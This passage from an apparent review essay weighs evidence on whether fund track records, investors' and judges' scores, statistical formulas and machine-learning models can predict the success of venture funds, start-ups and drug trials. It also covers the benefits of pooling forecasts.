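*Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2020), which Kaplan co-wrote, addressed both problems. It used payment records from the outside investors' own accounts and ranked each earlier fund by the returns investors could see when the firm raised its next fund. The published version (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,408 US venture funds started between 1984 and 2015, with returns up to the end of 2020.

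Their main measure is the public market equivalent (PME), which compares what investors got from a fund with what the same payments would have produced in the S&P 500 index. The venture funds had an average PME of 1.29, so their investors ended up with 29% more than the index would have given them.

For 765 of the funds, the researchers also knew how the firm's previous fund had done. The table shows how those 765 funds performed when the previous fund ranked in the top or bottom quarter of funds from its year. The last column gives the AUC for picking out top-quarter funds by the previous fund's rank, calculated here from the published counts.

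| How the previous fund was ranked | Next fund in top quarter, after a top-quarter fund | Next fund in top quarter, after a bottom-quarter fund | Average PME of next fund (after top / after bottom) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final returns | 45% | 10% | 2.22 / 0.75 | 0.68 |
| By returns known at fundraising | 33% | 18% | 1.81 / 1.01 | 0.58 |
| By returns known at fundraising, funds since 2001 | 30% | 13% | 1.37 / 1.05 | 0.57 |

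Persistence looks strong with hindsight, but less so with the information investors had at the time. On that information, a firm with a top-quarter record had a 33% chance of another top-quarter fund, compared with an average of 27% for all 765 funds. The difference in average returns is still large, so a record, like an NIH review score, is more useful for choosing many funds than for judging one.

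Early returns are a poor guide partly because they depend on estimated values for companies the fund still owns. Of the buyout funds that were in the top quarter when their firm raised its next fund, only 54% finished in the top quarter, and Harris and colleagues describe the pattern for venture funds as similar. Firms also choose when to raise money. Only 11% of the venture funds followed a fund that was in the bottom quarter when the new one was raised, so the data contain few firms with poor records.

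A regression that uses the size of the returns, not just their rank, gives clearer evidence of persistence. If one firm's fund had twice the PME of another's at the time of fundraising for the next fund, the first firm's next fund had a PME about 27% higher on average. The relationship was nearly the same before and after 2000. A fund's PME was also related, somewhat more weakly, to that of the firm's fund two earlier. For buyout funds, the same regressions showed no reliable relationship.

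The most recent results are provisional, because funds that started between 2013 and 2015 had turned less than 30% of their value into cash by the end of 2020. Leaving out funds that started after 2012 didn't change the conclusions.

Investors would not have gained much in recent decades by backing only firms with a good record. First-time venture funds since 2001 had an average PME of 1.45, slightly above the 1.37 for funds that followed a top-quarter one. But first-time funds were riskier, with 31% finishing in the bottom quarter, compared with 18% of funds that followed a top-quarter one. Some first-time funds may also have had experienced managers who had left established firms and taken their contacts with them.

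### Separating lasting differences from luck

Persistence can exist even when nobody can identify the better firms. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) illustrates this with 60 imaginary firms that each make two investments, where half of all the investments succeed. If success were a coin toss, about 15 firms would succeed twice, 30 once and 15 never. If the actual numbers were 20, 20 and 20, and the sample were large enough, there would be too many firms at the extremes for chance alone to explain, so the firms must differ in their chances of success.

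But two successes don't prove that a firm is among the best. If firms' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a firm with two successes has a 75% chance of succeeding next time and a 70% chance of being in the best third of firms.

Their full model applies this idea to the returns of real funds. It splits a fund's total return over ten years (on a logarithmic scale) into an average for comparable funds and three other parts:

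return = average + 10γ + (η₁ + η₂ + … + η₁₀) + ε.

The firm effect, γ, is the same in every year and for every fund the firm manages. Each η is a shock that affects all of the firm's funds in a single year. The last term, ε, is luck specific to one fund.

The yearly shocks matter because a firm's funds overlap. Suppose a firm runs two funds at once and both hold internet companies when internet shares soar. Both funds do well, so the firm appears to have repeated its success, but its third fund may start after the boom and get no benefit. With N years of overlap, the covariance between two funds' returns is

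100σ²(γ) + Nσ²(η),

where σ² is the variance of each term. Only the first part is lasting. Korteweg and Sørensen could separate the two because some pairs of funds overlap for longer than others, and any extra similarity between those pairs must come from the shared years.

Korteweg and Sørensen estimated the model on 842 venture funds, all started no later than 2001 and closed by the time of the study. Funds from the same venture firm overlapped by 5.8 years on average. With an adjustment for each fund's starting year, the covariance for a pair with that much overlap is 0.309 + 5.8 × 0.0386, or 0.53, and overlap accounts for 42% of it. Without the adjustment, overlap accounts for 62%. When they ran a regression like Kaplan and Schoar's using only pairs of funds that didn't overlap, they found no clear persistence, but there were few such pairs.

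Overlap can't easily explain the relationship that Harris and colleagues found at fundraising, because the earlier fund's return at that point comes from the years before the next fund started investing.

The table shows how much of the variance in fund returns comes from each part of the model, after adjusting for starting year. "Other" funds are mostly real estate funds and funds that invest in other funds.

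| Source of variation | Venture | Buyout | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting firm effect | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| Shocks shared by a firm's funds | 6% | 19% | 16% |
| Luck specific to the fund | 89% | 67% | 63% |

Venture returns are the noisiest because they depend on a few extreme successes. Venture funds in the sample earned an average of 17.7% a year, but the median fund earned 8.6%. The standard deviation was 55 percentage points, three times that of buyout funds. Returns were noisiest for funds that specialised in early-stage companies, where the firm effect explained 2% of the variance, compared with 14% for late-stage funds.

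A venture firm at the 75th percentile of the lasting effect could expect to earn 7.4 percentage points a year more, after fees, than one at the 25th. But it is hard to tell which firms are better. If returns followed a bell curve, an investor who chose the top quarter of firms by the return on one past fund would gain about 1.6 percentage points a year, compared with 7.0 for a perfect judge of firms. The investor would therefore get √0.051, or 23%, of the possible gain.

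Judging a firm on more funds improves reliability only slowly. The 5% in the table corresponds to the reliability of a single grant reviewer, which was about 20% in Norway. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five venture funds that don't overlap raises reliability to 21%, about the same as one reviewer. In Korteweg and Sørensen's full model, which allows for extreme returns, a firm in the top quarter after five funds has a 37% chance of truly belonging there, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random, and even after 50 funds the chance is only 53%. They conclude that investors would need to see 25 funds or more to identify a top firm with reasonable certainty, but about 95% of the firms in their data had managed five or fewer.

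The exact number of funds is less certain than this suggests. When Korteweg and Sørensen measured performance by the total money returned per dollar invested, ignoring timing, the firm effect explained 15% of the variance in venture returns instead of 5%. By the same formula, five funds would give a reliability of 0.48. They nevertheless report that investors learn about as slowly on this measure. On either measure, an investor who has seen one or two of a firm's funds can't be very confident about the firm.

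### Why successful firms don't absorb the gain in fees

All of these studies use returns after fees, which measure what investors keep, not everything the partners achieve. In principle, a skilled firm could raise its fees or enlarge its fund until investors earned no more than they could elsewhere. Its investors' returns would then show no persistence despite the firm's skill, so the weak persistence of buyout funds doesn't show that their managers lack skill.

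Hochberg and colleagues offer an explanation of why skilled venture firms don't keep all the gain from their skill. A fund's existing investors see how the partners work, so they learn more about the partners' skill than outsiders can from the returns. If those investors decline to join the next fund, outsiders will assume they know something bad. A skilled firm therefore can't simply replace them with investors willing to pay more, and it has to leave them part of the gain.

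The model also predicts that first-time funds will do worse than later ones, which doesn't fit the recent figures from Harris and colleagues. Korteweg and Sørensen suggest, more simply, that returns may last because investors who can recognise a skilled firm are as scarce as skilled firms. Some such investors seem to exist, since Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which funds that invest in venture funds earned enough to cover their own fees.

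### What early success leads to

Successful venture firms could stay successful because they have better judgment, give companies more help after investing, or have access to better companies in the first place. Nanda and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at individual investments. They followed US venture firms' investments from 1961 to 2008, which numbered 46,013 according to IESE Business School (2019), and checked which companies had gone public or been sold by 2016. About 20% of the investments ended in a public offering.

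They compared each firm's first ten investments with its later ones. One additional public offering among the first ten predicted a public offering rate about 1.5 percentage points higher on all later investments, or 8% above the average rate. About half of this increase reflected where and when firms invested. Among investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of development, the increase was 0.8 percentage points.

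Ten investments are a very noisy measure of a firm, so the 1.5 points can reflect substantial differences between firms. If each firm has its own fixed rate of public offerings, these rates average 20%, and investments succeed or fail independently, then a slope of 0.15 implies that the rates have a standard deviation of about five points. One firm might take 25% of its companies public and another 15%, a difference that would be hard to detect from their first ten investments.

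The advantage faded as firms made more investments. It was clear up to about the 60th company and almost gone after that. The average fund in the data held about 18 companies, so early success mattered into a firm's third or fourth fund. Some weak firms dropped out, which explains part of the fading, but the advantage also faded among firms that lasted.

Nanda and colleagues also report that within a firm, a run of successes tended to precede fewer successes, which they interpret as a return to the average. Part of this result follows from their method, which compares each firm with its own average. Above-average results in one period therefore require below-average results in another, even if the firm's chances of success never change. The finding that the effect of the first ten investments fades doesn't have this problem.

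### Access to deals or better choices

To test whether early success came from picking good companies, Nanda and colleagues looked at how well other investors had done, on average, with companies similar to a firm's first ten, at the same time and place. This average can't reflect the firm's talent for choosing or helping particular companies, but it predicted the firm's early success well. The part of early success that it predicted in turn predicted later success just as strongly as early success overall did. Many firms seem to have started well because they were investing in the right industry and region at the right time.

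Choosing promising industries or regions could itself be a skill, so the researchers checked what happened when firms moved into ones that were new to them. Firms with early successes chose no better than other firms.

After early success, firms invested alongside more partners and moved away from companies' first rounds of funding, when prospects are hardest to judge. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining persistence in success. Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success, even if lucky, gives a firm access to better deals. Entrepreneurs can often choose their investors, and a 2004 study by David Hsu found that they accept a lower price for their shares from a prestigious firm. Other venture firms also prefer to invite partners with a good reputation into deals.

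In this account, a successful firm can stay successful without having better judgment than other firms. For example, a famous firm might pick at random among companies of which 30% will go public, and so have a success rate of 30%. An unknown firm might see companies of which only 10% will go public, but choose well enough to have a success rate of 20%. The famous firm would have the better record even though the unknown firm has better judgment. Data on returns and public offerings cannot show this because they leave out the companies that each firm turned down.

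The evidence for access has weaknesses too. A firm that invests early in a booming industry may learn more about that industry than its rivals do, which would make it a better judge later. Adjusting for access can also remove real skill from the results, since other investors may invite a firm because they have seen it choose well. Counting public offerings treats an enormous success the same as a modest one. If the best investors stand out by finding the few companies that produce most of a fund's profit, or by cutting off failing companies sooner, the study by Nanda and colleagues would miss much of their skill. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only a firm's first investment in each company, so they could not see how well it decided whether to invest more.

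Other studies suggest that venture investors do more than benefit from their reputations. Sørensen (2007) found that companies were more likely to go public or be sold if their investors had made more previous investments. This could mean that experienced investors choose better, help more or get better offers. Nanda and colleagues found a similar relationship, but it reversed when they compared each firm with its own earlier results, so experience probably appears to help partly because better firms survive longer. They cite more direct evidence that investors help companies from a 2016 study by Shai Bernstein and colleagues, in which companies went public more often when their investors could monitor them more closely. But this help can explain persistence only if some firms are consistently better at it than others.

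The best argument for lasting skill comes from the records of individual partners. Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported in 2015 that partners within the same venture firm differed greatly in performance, and that these differences persisted. Partners share their firm's reputation, so it alone can't explain why some of them do better. Personal reputation could still explain the differences, because a partner with one famous success may be offered better investments afterward, and the study didn't separate this effect from better judgment. If skill belongs mainly to partners, a firm's advantage would fade as they retire or leave, which is another possible reason why its first ten investments eventually stop predicting its results. An investor would then learn more from the records of the people who will manage the next fund than from the firm's record.

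## Whether investors and judges can rank individual start-ups

A venture firm's returns depend on its judgment, but also on luck and on which companies approach it. Ratings that investors record before they know a company's outcome are a more direct test of that judgment.

### One venture firm's scores

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested in it. The firm had invested more than $1 billion over about ten years. The correlation between a company's average score and its return multiple (money returned divided by money invested) was 0.1. Companies that did extremely well had about the same spread of scores as companies that failed or did modestly.

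Kerr and colleagues do not report how many deals the correlation is based on. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.29, which is consistent with either no ability to rank companies or a useful ability to do so.

Range restriction probably lowered the correlation, because the firm had already rejected the companies it liked least. The returns were also very uneven, with about 60% of the investments losing money and 10% returning more than five times their cost. If the logarithms of the return multiples follow a bell curve that matches those percentages, even a score that followed a bell curve and ranked every company perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the multiples, because a straight line fits a few enormous values badly. On that assumption, a correlation of 0.1 with the multiples corresponds to about 0.2 with their logarithms.

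Kerr and colleagues also see the unevenness of returns as evidence that investors can't pick winners in advance. Of the US start-ups that first raised early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors, while 6% produced about half of the total return. Investors therefore lack near-perfect foresight, but they could still be able to rank start-ups usefully. If 1% of all start-ups became huge successes and 6% of an investor's choices did, the investor would be picking them at six times the base rate, even though most of the choices would fall short.

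Investors can make up for unreliable first impressions by paying for more information. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project would be worth 0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890 on average. Since that result comes only 10% of the time, the test is worth paying for if it costs less than $89. Venture firms do something similar when they invest in stages and abandon companies that miss their targets.

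### Companies that a fund turned down

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, followed the companies that an investor rejected as well as those it funded. They studied a Chicago fund that considered 8,815 very young companies between 2015 and 2021, scored 366 of them in detail and invested in 114. The table shows how companies in the fund's home region, the US Midwest, had done by March 2024.

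| Outcome | Not scored | Scored but rejected | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million of venture capital | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Failed, or raised nothing after 2019 and found no buyer | 56% | 32% | 26% |

Among the companies the fund scored, its decisions to invest predicted which would raise $10 million somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.61. But about 350 of the roughly 430 companies that raised that much were among the 5,000 it never scored. These misses weren't all errors of judgment, because a fund that makes 114 investments has to leave out most good companies, and this one passed on some because of their industry or valuation.

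The comparison may slightly overstate the fund's judgment. Jang and Kaplan assumed that companies missing from their database had raised nothing, and most of those were companies the fund hadn't scored. The fund also helped its own companies find later investors. Finally, companies raise money by persuading other venture firms, which may share the fund's tastes.

The fund scored each company's team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. The team score predicted whether a company would raise $1 million but not whether it would raise $10 million, while the product score predicted whether it would raise the larger amounts. Jang and Kaplan conclude that venture investors may give the team too much weight. That is plausible, but fewer than 30 of the scored companies raised $25 million, so there is little evidence about the biggest successes.

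### Short summaries at MIT

A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) provides a test in which mentors' ratings had little chance to affect the ventures' outcomes. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, followed 652 ventures that joined the service between 2005 and 2012. A staff member wrote a short summary of each venture's product, customers and problems, with only brief information about the founders. The summary went to an average of 144 volunteer mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives, and about six usually replied that they wanted to work with the venture.

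Scott and colleagues rated each venture by the share of mentors who offered to mentor it. Founders never learned this number, and the service gave each venture two to four mentors regardless of how many had offered. The outcome was whether the venture ever had regular sales, and 22.4% did.

Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have regular sales, after adjusting only for when they joined. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 and, if interest is normally distributed, an AUC of about 0.59. The service did little screening, so range restriction can't explain why these figures are low. But the mentors were choosing whom to help, and they might have ranked the ventures better if they had been asked to forecast sales.

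Simple facts about the ventures and their founders explained part of the relationship. Adjusting for the venture's industry, patents, links to academic research and legal status reduced the 5.4 points to about 4.0. Also adjusting for facts about the founder, such as being a student or having used the service before, reduced the figure only slightly further, to about 3.8. The mentors had therefore noticed something useful that these facts didn't capture.

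The mentors' ratings predicted sales for the 221 ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially those with patents or academic research behind them. For the 384 ventures in consumer products, consumer web services and business software, the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance. The later published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, reports the same difference among 537 ventures in high-growth industries. Scott and colleagues suggest that a software company can cheaply change its whole plan, so mentors may have judged an idea that the founders later dropped. A medical device built on a patent is more likely to reach the market in roughly its original form.

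In the research-heavy industries, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in the venture's own industry didn't predict success, while interest from other mentors did. But the specialists' rating was much noisier, because a venture had only about 30 mentors from its own industry and 110 from elsewhere. At the usual rate of 4.5%, only one or two of the 30 would volunteer, so the result doesn't show that specialists are worse judges.

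Among the roughly 120 ventures that had raised money from professional investors, mentors' interest no longer predicted sales, though the sample was too small to detect a weak relationship. But the result fits venture firms' own records, in which ratings poorly predict the success of companies that have already passed an investor's screening.

### Business-plan competitions

Nigeria's YouWiN! competition comes close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted for grants, in which a funder would award money without regard to review scores. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, follows the competition's 2011 entrants. After a first screening and a training course, 4,517 people submitted business plans averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with business experience scored the plans on ten criteria without knowing who had written them. The competition gave 480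 grants to the plans with the best national or regional scores and 720 more by lottery among the other semi-finalists. Winners received almost $50,000 on average.

Three years later, 94% of the winners were running a business, compared with 58% of the others. Because the grants helped, McKenzie and Sansone analysed the two groups separately. Among those who didn't win, the judges' scores had no clear relationship with survival, employment, sales or profits. Among winners, firms with better scores had more employees, but this relationship was no longer clear after adjusting for the size of the grant. Each group had more than 1,050 firms, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, so the scores can't have had much predictive value.

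The scores may have been unreliable. An independent team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original average on a 100-point scale, but two teams can have the same average and still disagree about every plan. Marking 4,517 plans at 30 to 45 minutes each would also have taken the 20 markers about 140 hours apiece, even if only one person read each plan.

One of the ten criteria, "ability to manage", predicted outcomes better than the total score did. Non-winners who scored high on it did better on all four outcomes, mainly because they were more likely to have a business at all. The score didn't clearly predict outcomes among winners, so it isn't a dependable guide either.

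Simple facts about the founders predicted results better than the judges did. Among non-winners, results were better for men, older entrants (the age limit was 40) and people who did well on an abstract-reasoning test. Models using these and a few other facts explained about 4–5% of the variation in employment, 8–12% in profits and 10–13% in sales, but almost none of the variation in winners' sales and profits. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who couldn't see an entrant's age or sex. A competition that used those facts to choose winners would discriminate against women and younger people.

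Judges did better in Ghana, where they could question the entrants. For *Identifying Gazelles*, Fafchamps and Woodruff (2014) asked small-business owners to write plans of six to eight pages and defend them before three or four judges. The sample had 335 owners, according to *Gazelles in Ghana*, a summary by the development research network J-PAL. Follow-up surveys measured the businesses' growth one and two years later. *Identifying Gazelles* reports that the panel's scores improved predictions of growth even after adjusting for the owner's ability and other survey answers, but that the survey answers explained more of the variation in growth than the scores did.

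Meeting the owners may have helped the judges, but the two competitions differed in other ways. As McKenzie and Sansone point out, the Ghanaian businesses were nine years old on average, so they had a record of past sales and profits, while most of the Nigerian entrants wanted to start new firms. The Ghanaian owners also learned their scores, which could have encouraged some and discouraged others.

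The most favourable evidence for judges comes from 87 competitions in the United States, where start-up founders presented their businesses to expert panels. Howell (2020), in *Reducing information frictions in venture capital*, found that the judges' rankings strongly predicted later success, even in competitions that didn't tell founders their rank. Encouragement from a high rank therefore can't be the whole explanation.

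Not all of the winners' later success reflects the judges' foresight, because winning itself helped them raise money. Howell compared ventures just above and just below the cut-off and found that winning a round raised the chance of outside funding by about 35%. The effect was largest among narrow winners that received no prize money, so investors seem to have treated the win as a sign of quality.

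Competitions also provide some evidence on whether projects that judges disagree about do better, which the studies of grant reviewers' preferences couldn't test. Gius used data from 67 venture competitions and found that ventures did better when the judges disagreed more about them. The 227 funded biomedical projects showed no such pattern. Start-up investors can gain far more from one great success than they lose on a failure, so a few enthusiastic judges may matter more for start-ups than for research.

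### How one success can decide a track record

Even an investor's average return over many companies can be unreliable evidence of skill, because a few very large successes can dominate it. In an invented example, each company that investor A backs has a 3% chance of returning 50 times the money invested, and each company that investor B backs has a 2% chance. All their other companies return half the money. A is the better investor, with a long-run average return of about 2.0 times the money invested, compared with about 1.5 times for B.

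After 20 investments each, A has the higher average return only 34% of the time. B is ahead 20% of the time, and they are tied 46% of the time, usually because neither has had a big success. One big success raises an investor's average from 0.5 to almost 3.0, more than enough to hide the real difference between A and B. Even after 100 investments each, B would be ahead about a quarter of the time.

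Jang and Kaplan's fund had one such success, a company that an acquirer had bought by the end of 2022 for almost 70 times what the fund had invested. The 89 investments with a reported multiple averaged about 3.0 when weighted equally, and would have averaged about 2.2 without that company. An investor comparing this fund with others would rank it quite differently depending on whether that sale was included.

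Counting how many companies reach some milestone gives a steadier ranking, but it can miss the biggest successes. The company that sold for almost 70 times the fund's investment had raised less than $1 million, so it is among the least successful by Jang and Kaplan's funding measures.

### Angel investors

Angel investors put their own money into young companies, and some belong to groups that hear pitches together. William Kerr, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied how much interest members of such groups showed in each proposal. Among the funded deals, they found that the correlation between interest and later success was below 0.1.

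Interest was more informative across all the proposals. Scott and colleagues report that 64% of the ventures attracted no interest in one group with more than 300 members, and that among ventures the angels didn't fund, those that had attracted more interest were more likely to raise venture capital later. This could mean that the angels recognised good companies, or only that venture firms like the same kinds of company.

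There is little good evidence on whether some individual angels are consistently better than others. A study of this would need a full list of each person's investments, including the failures, and Behrens (2020), in *Financing Biomedical Ventures*, describes angel funding as hard to study because it is so informal. Most angels also make too few investments for their records to be strong evidence of skill, since a single company may make the difference between a good record and a poor one. If 6% of companies return more than five times the investment, as in the venture capital data, an angel who picks ten at random has a 54% chance of picking none of them.

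Surveys that ask angels about their own returns may overstate them, because people with good results may be more willing to answer. Suppose 20 of 100 angels made four times their money and the other 80 got back 60% of it. If they all invested the same amount, the true average return is 1.28 times the money invested. If 60% of the successful angels answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, the survey average will be 2.06 times. Angels who forget small failed investments would raise the figure further. A survey average is hard to trust unless researchers can check it against records made at the time of each deal.

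## Statistical models, pooled forecasts and language models compared with experts

An expert's ratings can be informative even when the expert combines them badly. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in a 1954 book that compared human judgment with simple formulas. Grove and Meehl later collected 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the person. Its advantage is usually modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

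### Why a formula can beat the expert behind it

A bootstrap model, like the one Åstebro and Koehler fitted to the Canadian analysts' verdicts, can predict outcomes more accurately than the expert it imitates. This is surprising because the model is fitted only to that expert's judgments.

The explanation is consistency. A tired or distracted expert may give two similar projects different verdicts, while the formula always applies the same weights. Suppose an expert's verdicts J correlate at R with those of the bootstrap model M. With everything measured in standard deviations,

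J = R × M + √(1 − R²) × e,

where e is the part of the verdict that the model can't reproduce. The expert's validity is therefore

R × (validity of M) + √(1 − R²) × (validity of e).

If R is 0.8, the model's validity is 0.30 and e is pure noise, the expert's validity is only 0.24. But e may also reflect something the expert knows that is not in the model, such as a flaw that none of the criteria covers. In this example, the expert matches the model if e correlates with the outcome at just 0.10. A formula is therefore not guaranteed to beat the expert, and the Canadian analysts performed well against models fitted to their ratings.

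A linear model can predict well without exact weights. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even equal weights beat intuition at predicting numerical outcomes. For example, if the best weights for four uncorrelated criteria are 4, 3, 2 and 1, an equally weighted score has a correlation of 10 ÷ (2 × √30), or 0.91, with the best score, so it keeps 91% of the best score's validity. In an earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes claimed that even linear models with random weights did better than real judges, provided that each criterion counted in the right direction. Not needing exact weights is useful in R&D because few organisations have enough outcomes to estimate them well, though people still have to choose the criteria and rate the projects.

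### Venture capitalists against two formulas

*The potential of actuarial decision models* (Zacharakis and Meyer, 2000) compared 53 venture capitalists with two formulas that used the same information to predict whether each of 50 ventures would succeed. The first formula used the factors that venture capitalists had named as most important. It did better than 52 of the participants and tied with the remaining one. The second formula came from an earlier study of 36 high-technology ventures and did better than more than half of the participants.

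The first result is unlikely to be luck, because a formula with the same ability as the venture capitalists would have about a 1 in 54 chance of coming first. But its margin could still be small, and the study's abstract doesn't give the accuracy rates, the definition of success or the share of the 50 ventures that succeeded. Zacharakis and Meyer put the failure rate of venture-backed firms at 20%, with another 20% returning nothing to their investors. If the 50 ventures were typical, calling all of them successes would be right 80% of the time if success means survival, or 60% if it means some return. Without the missing details, we can't tell whether the formula was good at picking ventures or just closer to the base rate than the venture capitalists were.

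Zacharakis and Meyer attribute the formulas' success to their consistency. They suggest, for example, that an investor who knows an entrepreneur may overlook a weak product. The test also favoured the formulas, because participants had to work from standardised information and couldn't question the founders. It is therefore stronger evidence for using a formula to screen written proposals, as Zacharakis and Meyer recommend, than for using one to make the final investment decision.

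### Algorithms that choose start-ups

Newer studies compare investors with machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases without anyone specifying the formula. These comparisons are vulnerable to leakage, where the model uses information from after the decision date.

*It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2020) compared an algorithm with 255 business angels on a European investment platform. The algorithm learned to predict survival from 572 ventures that the angels hadn't funded, then selected portfolios from the 51 they had funded. Its portfolios returned an average of 7.26% a year, compared with 2.56% for the angels' own.

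The algorithm was less impressive at ranking the ventures. Its concordance index, a version of the AUC for survival times, was 0.60, about the same as the AUC for the MIT mentors. The gap in returns is also much less certain than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) implies, because the 32,500 simulated portfolios that Blohm and colleagues compared all drew on the same 51 ventures. A few lucky companies could have produced much of the difference. Most of the returns also came from the platform's valuations of companies that had not yet been sold.

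To limit leakage, Blohm and colleagues used founders' experience only up to the date of founding, and tweets only from a venture's first year. But they collected all the data in June 2018, when some ventures had already closed. If a failed venture had deleted its Twitter account, its record would show no tweets, and the algorithm could learn to treat missing tweets as a sign of failure. Measures of tweets were among the algorithm's most important inputs. They also didn't split the ventures by date, so the algorithm could learn from failures that happened after the investments it was evaluating.

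Experienced angels who avoided unusually large bets did better than the algorithm, with average returns of 13.77%. Blohm and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experience helps people suppress their biases. But the angels' bets and returns come from the same few years, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have identified the better angels beforehand.

Diag Davenport's much larger 2022 study covers 16,054 companies that had been through leading start-up programmes, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022). Davenport concluded that about half of the investments were "predictably bad", meaning an algorithm would have predicted lower returns from them than from readily available alternatives. He put the cost at $900 million on investments of $9 billion.

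LeCompte reports in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* that Davenport trained his algorithm on data from 2009–2013 and used it to make predictions for 2014–2016. This split stops the algorithm from learning directly from the later companies, but later information can still leak into the data. Jang and Kaplan object that the database, PitchBook, shows current information about a company rather than what investors knew when they invested. The algorithm's inputs included founders' backgrounds, and one detail linked to investors' decisions was how many board seats a founder held. If founders gain board seats because their companies do well, and the database records only the latest number, the algorithm will learn that board seats predict success, and it will look accurate in 2014–2016 because the data for those years contain the same error. Davenport states in his abstract, which Marginal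 Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022) reproduces, that he used information known at the time of investment. Settling the disagreement would require rerunning the analysis on dated copies of the database.

French data avoid this problem. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used a government survey that founders had answered when they started their companies, so later events couldn't change the inputs. The data covered 121,936 companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010. They trained their algorithm on the first three groups and tested it on the last. A little leakage may remain, because the outcomes of some companies founded in 2006 weren't yet known in early 2010.

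Lyonnet and Stern found that venture capitalists mostly backed companies that the algorithm also rated highly. The typical company they backed ranked at the 83rd percentile for its predicted chance of being sold or going public. But the investors chose some companies that the algorithm correctly predicted would do badly. Dropping the half of the portfolio that the algorithm ranked lowest would have raised the average return multiple by an estimated 40%. Investors also gave too much weight to some founder characteristics. Graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as their prospects justified, relative to the usual funding rate.

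The ranking is better evidence than the 40% because Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate most of the returns. They also didn't know which companies had looked for venture capital. This matters more for their claim that investors missed better companies elsewhere than for the 40%, which involves only companies that got venture capital.

Any advantage from machine learning may shrink as more investors use it. Bissoto (2024) found that machine learning improved predictions of venture investments, but also that some investors were already using it, which may have made outcomes less predictable in recent years.

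### Predicting drug approval

In 2019, Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong used machine learning to predict drug approvals, with data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-disease pairs. Their models had an AUC of 0.78 after Phase II and 0.81 after Phase III. Clinical investigators achieved 0.76 when they forecast their own trials, but they had a harder task, because the models already had the results of the completed trials. Those results were among the models' most useful inputs.

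The relevant figure for a company deciding whether to pay for Phase III is therefore 0.78, because the 0.81 applies only after the company has spent the money. Trial status and duration were also important inputs, and they would reveal the result if someone reused the model to forecast the trial itself.

Publishing forecasts before the results arrive rules out this kind of leakage. The drug company Insilico Medicine did this with its own prediction system and reported in 2023 that 79% of its forecasts had been right for Phase II trials whose results were known by then. But only 28% of Phase II projects pass in Chancellor's industry data, so someone who always forecast failure would be right about 72% of the time. The system may still have been better at identifying successes, but we can't tell from its accuracy rate alone.

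### What pooling adds

Averaging forecasts can improve them for the same reason that averaging reviewers' scores makes the scores more reliable. For the Brier score, the gain has an exact formula:

score of the average forecast = average score of the individual forecasts − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three experts give a project a 30%, 60% and 90% chance, and it succeeds. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.22. Their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is lower by 0.06, the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast never scores worse than the members' average score, although the best member may beat it, as here. Averaging forecasts could have lowered the oncologists' average Brier score of 0.29 by up to about 0.04, if most of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement about the same trials.

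Pooling forecasts doesn't correct errors that the forecasters share. The cancer researchers gave the mouse replications a 75% chance of success on average, and all five failed. Their pooled forecast would have had a Brier score of about 0.56, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

A prediction market pools beliefs through trading. In a market on replications, a contract might pay $1 if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. Traders who feel sure can bet more, so their views count for more than in a simple average. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four such forecasting projects, covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The markets correctly predicted the results for 73% of the findings. Their prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the participants' average survey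 answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking many people, which a funder could do with a short questionnaire.

### Language models that may remember the outcome

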